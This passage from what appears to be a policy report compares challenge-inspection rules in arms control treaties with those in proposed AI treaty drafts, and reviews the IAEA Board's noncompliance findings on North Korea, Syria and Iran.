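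Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an inspection goes ahead only if the treaty's Executive Council votes for it. An abstention therefore helps the accused state, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention it helps the accuser. The test-ban rule is easier to defend because the members share much of the evidence. A global network of detectors monitors for explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, and for radioactive material (Open Nuclear Network, 2024). A data centre distributes the results to all members, so a government that doubts an accusation can examine the readings for itself. But the treaty has not entered into force, and nobody knows how its council would vote.

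The IAEA, rather than a rival state, initiates a special inspection. It can seek one when routine inspections and the state's explanations have not given it enough information. It needs the state's agreement to visit additional places, though its Board can demand access if the matter is urgent. The agency requested a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, after other governments had supplied intelligence, and North Korea refused. Because the agency makes the request, governments do not have to make an accusation, but the agency has to deal with any refusal.

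Negotiators have usually given challenge inspections to international staff. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examines who carries out each form of verification, using a database of arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. International bodies were responsible for 9 of the 13 arrangements for challenge inspections, but for only 21% of all verification arrangements. The sample is small, and it shows what negotiators were willing to sign rather than what worked.

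### Why nobody has asked

Before the chemical convention took effect, intelligence agencies had concluded that about two dozen countries had chemical weapons programmes, according to *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* in Issues in Science and Technology. The United States later repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba accused the United States of violations at its base in Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser requested an inspection.

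One explanation is that an accuser fears an inspection that finds nothing. Suppose the accuser is 80% sure that a site hides chemical weapons, but the host has several days to move them, so inspectors have only a 50% chance of finding them if the accuser is right. The inspection would then find nothing 60% of the time. Such a result should lower the accuser's own estimate only to 67%, since the host may have moved the weapons, but most other governments would probably take the report to clear the host.

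The American, British and French missile strikes on Syria in April 2018 are a good test of this explanation. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) takes up a question from Paul Walker, a disarmament specialist at the environmental organisation Green Cross International, who asked why the United States did not request inspections of Syria's chemical weapons sites if it knew enough about them to bomb them. Fear that Syria would empty the sites first is a better answer than doubt about them, since a missile gives less warning than an inspection request. Doubt is unconvincing because the United States was sure enough to bomb the sites. But the Pentagon acknowledged that Syria had probably kept some ability to use chemical weapons after the strikes, which also left other governments without an independent account of what had been in the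 buildings.

A request can also expose intelligence sources, because the accused state receives it before the inspectors arrive. If the request names one locked building on a large base, the host may work out who the source was. The strikes also revealed what the United States knew, but only after it had used the information. The risk of exposing a source would deter an accuser whose evidence comes from a spy, but it does not explain why nobody has made a request based on commercial satellite images or the testimony of people who have already fled.

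The accused state can also retaliate with a request of its own. Had the United States asked to inspect an Iranian factory, Iran could have asked to inspect an American military laboratory the same week, and 31 Council members would probably not have voted to stop it. Governments took this possibility seriously, and Britain held trial inspections at its own government sites, partly to practise protecting secrets. Issues in Science and Technology warned that if Congress exempted American sites from parts of the convention, other countries would turn down American requests. But retaliation is less of a threat to states with few secrets, which must include some of the convention's 193 members.

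Easier alternatives seem to explain more of governments' reluctance to request inspections. A government can accuse a rival in a speech or an annual report without giving evidence to the OPCW or being contradicted by inspectors. It can also raise the matter privately or impose sanctions based on its own intelligence. The United States and Cuba both made accusations without requesting an inspection, even though they differed greatly in power and in the secrets they had to protect. An inspection is worth the trouble mainly to a government that needs to convince others and expects the inspectors to find something.

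*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) offers another explanation, that governments do not invoke these inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron. The patron could not stop a chemical inspection by itself, since that takes 31 votes. It could still punish the accuser, or veto Security Council sanctions afterwards, which would make a successful inspection less useful. This explanation fits Syria, which Russia protected. But nobody has requested an inspection of a state without a patron either, so we cannot tell from the record how much patrons matter.

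The procedure may also work without being used. A state that expects inspectors may decide not to cheat, or may answer questions more fully, though nobody can count any violations prevented this way. This defence of the procedure weakens with time, because a government that has watched decades of accusations pass without a request for inspection has little reason to expect one.

### The inspection clauses of the AI drafts

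The MIRI draft allows a challenge inspection when there is credible information about dangerous AI activities. Any party can request one, and the Executive Council can propose one after the Technical Body analyses the evidence. The Council must approve each inspection by consensus. The accused state must then open the site within 24 hours. Until it does, others may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The accuser and the accused must both approve the inspectors, and each party can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

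As the Council's only initial members, the United States and China each have a veto over inspections of themselves. Either might agree to an inspection to clear its name, but if it had something to hide, it could refuse without breaking the agreement. A third country could be inspected over its objection, but only if both powers wanted the inspection.

Scher and colleagues say they modelled this procedure on the chemical convention, but they reversed its most important feature. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it, whereas the draft requires the Council's approval, so a deadlock blocks the inspection. The difference is greatest in a council of two. If the convention's rules applied to a Chinese request to inspect an American site, neither country could vote, so the inspection would go ahead because nobody could stop it. If the only change to the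 draft were to bar both countries from voting, nobody could approve the inspection.

*Article X* of the treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has nearly the same wording as the MIRI draft's article on inspections, but it lets a majority of the treaty's 15-member council approve an inspection. The council could therefore send inspectors to the United States or China over the objections of both.

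| Procedure | Who can start it | If the council is evenly split | Who chooses the inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member | The inspection goes ahead | The Director-General |
| MIRI draft | Any party or the Council | No inspection | Accuser and accused must both approve them |
| Book treaty | Any party or the council | No inspection | Accuser and accused must both approve them |

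Even under majority rule, a state could use its power to reject inspectors as a second veto. Under both AI drafts, the secretariat would keep lists of inspectors whom the parties have approved, which should save time, but neither draft limits how many names a state may reject. A state could accept only a few people, none of whom had ever worked with large clusters, and then allow every inspection knowing how little the team would understand. The agreement could require each state to accept a minimum number of qualified inspectors and forbid it to remove names after an inspection has been requested.

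The limit of 20 inspections a year protects states from harassment, whereas the convention relies on the Council's power to stop abusive requests and charge for them. The limit also leaves too few challenge inspections to use them for searching. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a secret data centre. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines that draw similar power, and visiting them all at 20 a year would take about seven years. Such visits would have to be part of ordinary monitoring, with challenge inspections reserved for places where several kinds of evidence suggest a violation.

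Andersson Sundén and colleagues would let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would remove both the fear of retaliation and the American and Chinese vetoes, but false alarms would also trigger inspections. The day-long power test has a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If inspectors ran it every day at 100 compliant sites, it would raise about 37 false alarms a year, nearly twice the MIRI limit for one country. An automatic trigger should therefore require two kinds of evidence that are unlikely to be wrong at the same time, such as a power alarm and a failed re-run of declared work.

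### Fourteen hours against six days

At half its theoretical maximum in 8-bit arithmetic, the 20,000-chip site could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours. Under the MIRI draft, five days for clarification and 24 hours for access add up to at least six days, even if the Council approves the inspection the moment it is asked. The number of chips that could finish a run in that time is

N = 10^24 / (10^15 × t),

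where 10^15 is the number of operations each chip performs per second and t is the time in seconds. Six days is 518,400 seconds, so any cluster above roughly 2,000 H100-equivalents could finish first.

The draft also lets the accuser take a request straight to the Council without waiting for clarification. The table shows how much this would help and how the draft compares with the chemical convention. It covers the case in which the host uses all its allowed time and nobody else causes a delay. The last column applies to further training of existing models, for which the draft's limit is lower.

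| Procedure | Time before inspectors enter | H100-equivalents that could reach 10^24 FLOP first | H100-equivalents that could reach 10^23 FLOP first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, direct request | 24 hours | 11,600 | 1,200 |
| Chemical convention, quickest case, from 12 hours' notice | 39 hours | 7,100 | 710 |
| Chemical convention, slowest case, from 12 hours' notice | 5 days | 2,300 | 230 |
| MIRI draft, clarification first | 6 days | 1,900 | 190 |

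Even the direct route is too slow for the site in the running example, which could perform 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP in the 24 hours before it must admit inspectors. These figures also count only the time after the request, and the run may be nearly over by then.

Shortening the deadline would not help much. The MIRI draft suggests that inspectors be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours of an international airport, so the drive could take most of the 14 hours. Many sites will also belong to private companies. Under American rules for chemical inspections in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), an owner can withhold consent, and the government must then seek a criminal warrant. When another state asks for clarification, companies also have five working days to answer the government's questions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which could use up all five days in the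 MIRI draft. An AI agreement would need domestic laws that let a judge approve entry within hours.

Inspectors who already work at the site could act much sooner. If the 20,000-chip site had resident inspectors, which the MIRI draft allows, an alarm there might not require a challenge inspection. But the draft also allows less physical access at sensitive sites, and an undeclared site would have no inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues likewise make continuous monitoring the main method and inspections the backup. They found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

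An inspection request could also trigger limits on what the chips can do while the inspectors travel. According to Scher and colleagues, training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. The draft lets the Technical Body restrict those connections, so it could slow them at the suspected site while the operator keeps serving users. An honest operator would lose less than in a full shutdown. The restriction would give less protection if developers learned to train well over slow connections. The draft also lets either power veto the restriction.

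### What inspectors would still find

The delay matters much less when the accusation is that an undeclared site exists. Twenty thousand chips would fill 2,500 eight-chip servers, and a state could hardly remove them in 24 hours while inspectors searched every vehicle. The inspectors would not have to show what the chips had computed, because keeping a cluster of that size undeclared is already a breach. Thirty American inspectors did similar work at Votkinsk, where they lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, since a truck carrying a missile is hard to disguise.

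A trained model is much easier to remove. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 100 gigabytes. A connection of 25 gigabits per second could send it abroad in about 32 seconds, and guards at the gate would not see the transfer. If the alarm came from a declared site, inspectors arriving on the sixth day would find the chips they expected, but a careful violator would already have deleted the model and its training data.

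Inspectors could compare the operator's account with evidence the operator could not easily change, such as power readings the secretariat had stored. They could also question engineers separately about what ran on the night of the alarm. But managed access would have to work differently from how it works in a chemical inspection, because a host that could log off its computers would hide the main evidence of what they had done. Inspectors at a data centre should instead have a right to check work logs and stored models with automated tools that do not show them the contents.

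The MIRI draft partly provides for this. It requires developers to give the Technical Body, on request, copies of a model during and after an approved training run. But it sets no period for keeping logs, and the duty to hand over copies does not clearly extend to a site whose operator claims to do no training there.

The operator of such a site could register a cryptographic fingerprint of every model it runs. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one of the model's parameters changes the code. Inspectors could then check servers at random for unregistered models. If an unregistered model remained on 125 of the 2,500 servers, or 5%, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those servers. The check would miss a model the operator had already deleted, and finding an unregistered model would not prove the operator had trained it there.

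Logs and saved copies would be more useful when a developer admits to a run but says it stayed within the limit. Suppose its log lists 45,000 training steps of 2 × 10^19 FLOP each, for a total of 9 × 10^23. Inspectors could re-run a few steps to check how much compute each one uses. They could also run the listed number of steps from one saved copy and check whether the result matches the next copy, within the margin of error for such re-runs. If the developer had left 10,000 steps out of the log, the run would really have used 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and at least one interval between copies should fail this test.

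Developers would resist handing over copies, because a model's parameters may be their most valuable secret and, under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both receive everything the Technical Body receives. The copies could stay at the site under seal, with only their fingerprints going to the secretariat. This would fit the draft's rule that inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from a training facility. An operator could still destroy a sealed copy but could not replace it with an altered one unnoticed. These measures would not recover a forbidden model that had already left the site, and its new owner could run it or train it further on undeclared chips.

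## The IAEA Board's findings on North Korea, Syria and Iran

In the IAEA's three hardest cases, the state hid or removed evidence before inspectors could examine it. North Korea hid nuclear waste, Syria levelled the remains of a bombed building, and Iran cleaned up places where inspectors wanted to take samples. The Board of Governors still found all three states in noncompliance, and Iran twice, although it never had proof that any of them had put nuclear material into a weapon.

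### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. In its first declaration, the government reported separating about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990, at its nuclear complex in Yongbyon. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant and sent the dust to laboratories to date the separation. Reactor plutonium contains plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separating the plutonium removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero. About 5% of the plutonium-241 has decayed after one year and about 14% after three, so the ratio of the two substances shows how long ago the separation took place. The dust from Yongbyon gave several dates, although North Korea had declared only one operation.

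The plutonium that North Korea showed the inspectors also differed in composition from the traces in its waste. This meant there had to be more waste somewhere, and probably more plutonium. The agency could not tell whether the missing plutonium was a few grams or the several kilograms needed for a bomb.

American satellite images then showed what looked like two waste stores at Yongbyon that North Korea had tried to disguise. Samples from them could have shown how much plutonium the plant had produced. In February 1993 the agency's Director General, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both places. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unconnected to its nuclear work. Blix showed the images to the Board in a closed session, and the Board called on North Korea to let the inspectors in.

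North Korea responded in March by announcing that it would leave the NPT. In April, over China's opposition, the Board adopted a single resolution that found North Korea in noncompliance and reported it to the UN Security Council. The Board also stated, in the wording of paragraph 19, that the agency was not able to verify that there had been no diversion. North Korea complained that the agency was acting on intelligence from a hostile power and cited American military exercises with South Korea as a threat. It suspended its withdrawal in June, just before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

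The complaint about intelligence was only partly justified. The images came from an enemy of North Korea, but the agency had found the discrepancy in its own samples and used the images only to work out where to look next. The Board did not have to decide how much plutonium was missing, since North Korea had refused an inspection that could have settled the question. An AI inspectorate could be in a similar position if the power records it held showed much more computation than an operator's logs. It would know that the logs were incomplete, but not whether the missing work was a small experiment or a forbidden run.

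### Syria, 2007–11

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The following spring the United States told the IAEA that the building had been a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help, and supplied photographs. By the time inspectors visited in June 2008, Syria had cleared away the rubble and put up a new building, but the inspectors' samples still contained particles of chemically processed uranium. Syria maintained that the destroyed building had been an ordinary military one and suggested that the uranium had come from the Israeli missiles, an explanation the agency thought unlikely. Syria did not let inspectors return to the site or visit three other places that might have been connected to it.

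In 2008 the secretariat reported only that the building had features similar to those of a reactor site. By May 2011, with its questions still unanswered, it had concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. In June the Board found Syria in noncompliance for secretly building it and reported the case to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and many other members abstained. Russia argued that a building that no longer existed could not threaten international peace. That argument addressed whether the Security Council needed to act and left open whether Syria had broken its agreement.

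For more than a decade nobody could check the Board's conclusion. After Assad's government fell in 2024, its successor opened the suspected sites to inspectors, and in July 2026 it told the agency about a site the old government had never declared. Hürriyet Daily News' *Watchdog finds ‘tons’ of nuclear material in Syria* quotes the foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, as saying that Syria declared it "of our own free will". Rafael Grossi, who now heads the IAEA, said inspectors had to knock down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the hidden uranium, according to Antena 3's *Regimul Assad construia în Siria un reactor nuclear*, a Romanian news report.

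IAEA inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, with 55 tonnes in fuel rods and the rest in scrap and waste, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. Excavation at Dair Alzour uncovered cooling infrastructure that the agency considers consistent with a reactor. According to ABC News' *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad* (2026), the agency also linked three other locations to the site, including one for making fuel or preparing uranium for it and one connected with planned reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel.

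Even with this evidence, the secretariat has worded its findings carefully. In its September 2026 report, it was "able to establish" that Assad's government had failed to declare nuclear material, facilities and activities. But it kept its earlier wording that the bombed building was "very likely" a reactor, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*. The two statements are compatible because hiding 73 tonnes of uranium would have been a breach even if the building had been something else. Grossi was more direct with reporters, describing the reactor's design as very efficient at making material for weapons, but he added that nobody could judge the old government's intentions.

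On 9 September 2026 the Board ended the 2011 finding against Syria without objection, adopting a resolution proposed by Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia. The resolution commends Syria for resolving its noncompliance and reminds it that its obligations continue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria’s past* (2026). Syria's foreign ministry called the decision an "important diplomatic and legal achievement" (Yeni Şafak, *Syria hails IAEA move to close nuclear file as 'historic'*). The agency is still investigating, and Farrey asked for further updates on where the material came from in the British statement to the Board (*Syria*, 2026).

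Iran used the same meeting to criticise the original finding. *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), from Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, argued that the agency should not base conclusions solely on satellite images, third-party information and uncorroborated inferences. This is a sensible general rule, but it doesn't fit the Syrian case well, because by 2011 the agency also had uranium particles from its own samples. Iran had a better point about the bombing. According to its statement, a senior IAEA official had acknowledged a week earlier that past attacks had impeded inspectors' access. Syria made the damage worse by clearing the site.

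The later discoveries support the 2011 finding, though most findings made on incomplete evidence get no such support. They also show how much inspectors can miss, since the agency investigated Syria for years and apparently learned of the hidden uranium only when a new government chose to declare it.

### Iran's first finding, 2002–15

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed that Iran was building a secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The centrifuges used for this can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Inspectors visited in early 2003 and over the following months established that Iran had imported uranium without declaring it, tested centrifuges with some of it and separated a small amount of plutonium.

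In November 2003, the secretariat described all this as a series of failures by Iran to meet its safeguards obligations. It said it had so far found no evidence linking the undeclared work to a weapons programme, but could not yet conclude that Iran's nuclear programme was entirely peaceful. The Board deplored Iran's conduct but did not use the word "noncompliance". Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections, and a report to the Security Council might have ended that arrangement.

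The arrangement broke down in August 2005, when Iran resumed converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. In September the Board found that Iran's many failures and breaches constituted noncompliance, with Russia and China abstaining. The secretariat had reported most of the breaches almost two years earlier. The delay allowed time for diplomacy, but it also let Iran argue that the Board was punishing it for resuming an activity the NPT allows.

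The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, this time with Russia's and China's support. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had been following voluntarily, and continued enrichment. The Security Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions.

The agency separately investigated whether Iran had worked on weapons themselves, for example by researching detonators. In December 2015, after Iran and six powers had concluded a nuclear deal, the agency judged in its final assessment that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued afterwards. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies, and it had no credible signs of such work after 2009. The Board then closed the inquiry. Despite the agency's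 findings, Iran has since presented the closure as proof that nothing remained to explain.

### Uranium at undeclared sites

The second finding began with samples from a warehouse in Turquzabad, near Tehran. Inspectors visited it in 2019, the year after Israel announced that its agents had taken an archive of nuclear documents from Tehran. They found particles of processed uranium, although Iran had never declared any nuclear material there. They later found similar particles at two other undeclared places, Varamin and Marivan. Such particles show that somebody once handled uranium nearby or brought contaminated equipment to the site, but not how much uranium there was or where it went.

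Iran replied that it had declared everything required, and at one point suggested possible sabotage. The agency did not find Iran's explanations technically credible. Grossi told the Board in June 2025 that Iran had repeatedly either failed to answer questions or given answers that were not credible, and that it had tried to "sanitize the locations", UN Geneva reported. He added that the agency could not determine whether the programme was exclusively peaceful. He left the Board to decide how to characterise Iran's conduct.

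The Board had already passed five resolutions calling on Iran to cooperate, in June 2020, June and November 2022, and June and November 2024. In the preamble to its resolution of 12 June (IAEA, 2025), the Board listed all five and regretted that they had not worked. It also mentioned the unexplained particles, the clean-up of the sites and the missing information about the current location of the uranium or contaminated equipment. On this basis, the Board found Iran in noncompliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions.

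The Board decided that Iran's many failures since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared locations constituted noncompliance with its safeguards agreement. This is how the decision is summarised in the Director General's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian. The Board did not find that Iran had diverted uranium to weapons, and it did not need to, since a refusal to cooperate can be enough for a finding of noncompliance.

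Iran's atomic energy organisation responded by announcing plans for a new enrichment plant and higher production. On the same day, Iran declared to the agency an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors had never seen. They planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel attacked Iran that morning and the inspection never took place.

The Board found Iran in breach in June 2025, a date confirmed by the resolution itself and the Director General's report. The finding covered six years of conduct that ended the day before the first bombs fell. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (October 2026) wrongly dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the bombed sites. This mistake changes the case against Iran, because Iran could have blamed the bombing if the Board had found it in breach for closing those sites.

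### From finding to report

The IAEA stopped verification in Iran when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June 2025. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi, the agency's director general, replied that nothing could suspend a safeguards agreement. In September he and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections might resume. By November Iran had taken no steps to carry it out, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025). On 20 November the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to urge Iran to comply fully, and Iran formally cancelled the Cairo agreement. The resolution gave Iran a reason to cancel, but the inspectors lost little in practice because the agreement had never worked.

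Before the war, the agency had been asking about traces of undeclared uranium, probably from work done long ago. After the war began, it also could not account for uranium that Iran had declared. Before the attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade and enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors would normally check such material every month. In January 2026 the agency warned Iran that without information and access it could not conclude that none of the declared material had been diverted.

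The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. On 10 June the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution calling on Iran to give a full account of its enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution ordering Iran disclosure* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Niger voted against the resolution, and that Iran rejected it in a joint statement with Russia and China that cited security concerns after the attacks.

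On 9 September, the day it closed the Syrian case, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The same three states opposed the resolution. One member did not vote because it was behind on its payments to the agency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*. The Board asked Grossi to forward this resolution and the earlier ones, so the Security Council received the 2025 finding together with the newer dispute about access.

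The United States, Britain, France and Germany, which sponsored the resolution, presented it as a formality. Their joint statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (Farrey, 2026), described reporting as a "mandatory action" that the Board had postponed for more than a year to give Iran further chances. The table compares this delay with the earlier cases.

| Case | First evidence | Finding | Time to finding | Further time until report to the Security Council |
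|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Samples, 1992 | April 1993 | Less than a year | None |
| Syria | Bombed building, September 2007 | June 2011 | 3 years 9 months | None |
| Iran, first finding | Natanz revealed, August 2002 | September 2005 | 3 years 1 month | About 4 months |
| Iran, second finding | Particles, 2019 | June 2025 | About 6 years | About 15 months |

North Korea's case moved fastest, probably because it refused a specific request and then announced that it was leaving the treaty. Iran answered some questions and allowed some visits, so members could hope at each meeting that the next would bring more cooperation. Even North Korea's case took about ten months from the first inspections, long enough for the 20,000-chip site to complete a 14-hour run about 500 times.

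### How Iran, Russia and China object

Before the September vote, Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that Article XII.C of the agency's Statute requires "credible and verifiable evidence of a safeguards breach". He pointed out that the Director General never reported a verified diversion, and that the agency has not reported the diversion of "even one gram" in 25 years of inspections. He concluded that the Board cannot order Iran to remedy a violation that the agency cannot establish.

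Najafi is right that the agency has not established diversion, but the Board had not accused Iran of it. The Board found that Iran had failed to cooperate, and it had a record of unanswered questions and five earlier resolutions to support that finding. A defender of Iran could still object, with reason, that "failure to cooperate" is a vague charge, since the agency decides which answers are credible. The agency could reduce this weakness by publishing Iran's explanations alongside its technical reasons for rejecting them.

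Najafi's second argument is that Iran has "neither stopped nor suspended its safeguards obligations" but cannot carry them out because of the war. He says the attacks have made safe access to the sites "materially impossible" and that the agency itself withdrew its inspectors because of the danger. He relies on Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a state may suspend an obligation if events make it impossible to perform or radically change the circumstances. The sponsors accept that safety concerns have affected inspections. But they reply, citing the agency, that no technical or nuclear safety reason now prevents the inspectors from returning, and that nothing can suspend the safeguards agreement.

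The argument that compliance is impossible is strongest for a tunnel that might collapse or be attacked again. It is weaker for written information, which Iran could send to Vienna without letting anyone into a damaged building. But Iran has another reason to withhold that information. If it told the agency where its enriched uranium was and the location leaked, its enemies could target the site. According to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran has complained to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. A government with nothing to hide might also keep quiet in that position, so Iran's silence since June 2025 is weaker evidence of diversion than it would have been in peacetime. The original finding is unaffected because it concerned the years before the attacks.

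Najafi also accuses the Board of "selective amnesia" for ignoring the closure of the weapons inquiry in 2015. But the Board could hardly have resolved questions in 2015 about particles that inspectors first found in 2019. The 2015 decision still shows why a board that closes a case should record exactly which questions it considers settled and what new evidence would reopen them.

He also objects that the agency has behaved as if the attacks never happened. The Director General's report of November 2026 contradicts this, since in it Grossi repeats that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter, international law and the agency's Statute. The sponsors of the Board's resolution are in a weaker position, because the United States had bombed the sites it was asking Iran to open. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, accused them of using the disruption they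 had caused as a pretext for the resolution.

On the day of the vote, Russia, China and Iran issued a joint statement saying that the decision to report Iran "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicising a technical matter, according to the Arms Control Association. Najafi adds that two permanent members of the Security Council, evidently Russia and China, reject the return of its old resolutions on Iran. The 2015 deal had suspended those resolutions, and the other side invoked a procedure for restoring them in 2025. Russia and China therefore dispute both the Board's decision and part of the law on which the sponsors rely. In 2006, they voted to report Iran and then let the Security Council impose sanctions that either could have vetoed.

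### The Security Council meeting and the November Board

The Security Council met on 27 October 2026 and first voted on whether to discuss the matter. The result was 11 in favour and 2 against, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026). Russia and China voted against but could not block the discussion, because permanent members have no veto over procedural questions. Russia rejected the legality of the meeting, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026), a report by the Iranian state media outlet Press TV. Grossi told the members that Iran had not provided the information and access the agency needed at any site, attacked or not, except the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

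NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* reports that Iran's UN envoy, Amir Saeid Iravani, called the meeting an example of an "established double standard" that shielded the aggressor and criticised the victim. He also criticised the Security Council's silence about the strikes.

In the November report, the secretariat wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* adds that the agency acknowledged the attacks had created an unprecedented situation and proposed gradual steps towards the inspectors' return. Tabnak's introduction to its text of the report correctly explains that the report does not prove that any material went to weapons. The agency has lost track of the uranium, so it would have to write the same thing whether the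 uranium was under rubble or in a secret plant.

Iran told the agency that month that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was openly threatening further attacks. It also reaffirmed its "firm commitment" to resume full safeguards once legal and practical conditions allowed. At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They noted that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about the enriched uranium for a year and a half, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Najafi answered that blaming Iran for the disruption would reverse cause and effect, as Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports.

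A separate dispute concerns the enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant almost a year and a half ago but has still not told inspectors exactly where it is. The agency does not know whether it contains nuclear material or what condition it is in. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that was among the targets of the 2025 attacks, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

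## When a finding is political, and what limits it

Russia, China and Iran made a familiar complaint in September 2026 when they said the Board risked politicizing a technical matter. Findlay observed in 2015 that every noncompliance case the IAEA had handled had caused political controversy. A finding is politicized when it is influenced by interests unrelated to whether the evidence shows a breach. A finding can still be correct when a state has an interest in the outcome. The United States wanted to expose Syria's secret nuclear work, and the uranium that inspectors found in 2026 shows that Syria had done such work.

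### Four kinds of political influence

Voting with allies is the easiest kind to see. Many developing countries on the IAEA Board belong to the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), a group of more than a hundred states outside the big military alliances. According to a June 2011 analysis from the Carnegie Endowment, many of these countries set up a NAM chapter in Vienna in 2003, and its talking points came to prevail among many Board members. These included states that had refused to support the 2005 finding against Iran and many that had recently abstained on Syria. Western members responded by discounting the abstentions and giving up the Board's tradition of consensus.

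Governments also time findings to suit their diplomacy. John Bolton, then a senior US arms control official, hoped to have Iran referred to the Security Council in June 2003, the month of the agency's first written report. He admits in his memoirs, quoted by Findlay, that he was not confident the Council would act but wanted to "check the IAEA/UN box" before moving on to other measures. The United States backed a European resolution against Iran in June 2024, when voting against it would have exposed the administration to charges of weakness in an election year, according to Al-Monitor (2024). A Western diplomat described the June 2026 resolution as a way to "keep diplomatic pressure on Iran" (AM 920 The Answer's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*).

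A third target of political pressure is the secretariat's wording, because the Board tends to repeat it. In 2003 the United States pressed Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's Director General, to use the word "noncompliance" in his first report on Iran. Other governments pressed the secretariat to leave it out, the former inspector Olli Heinonen told Findlay. The agency's lawyers advised that ElBaradei could choose which word to use, and that "breach" meant the same thing. He wrote "breach" in November, and the Board copied the word in its resolution. The American governor on the Board then accused the agency of dismissing facts that its own investigation had disclosed.

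Australia's delegation and others thought that avoiding the word was itself a political choice. Findlay replies that the secretariat stayed out of a political argument by describing the facts and leaving the label to the Board. His answer is convincing if the description is complete, because a milder word does little harm in a report that still lists every undeclared shipment. Accused states have also applied pressure. The Carnegie Endowment reported that Iran, with support from other NAM members, openly challenged the leadership of ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, at the Board's September 2010 meeting.

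A government may also trade its vote for something it wants from another government, as India is widely thought to have done in 2005.

### India's vote on Iran

In July 2005 the United States and India announced an agreement to open civilian nuclear trade to India, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT. Congress still had to approve it, and several members warned India to cooperate on Iran. On 13 September President George W. Bush met Prime Minister Manmohan Singh in New York. The two sides had first decided not to meet, but Rediff reported that Washington then pressed for a meeting so that Bush could tell Singh how much Iran mattered. US officials denied that they were holding the nuclear agreement hostage.

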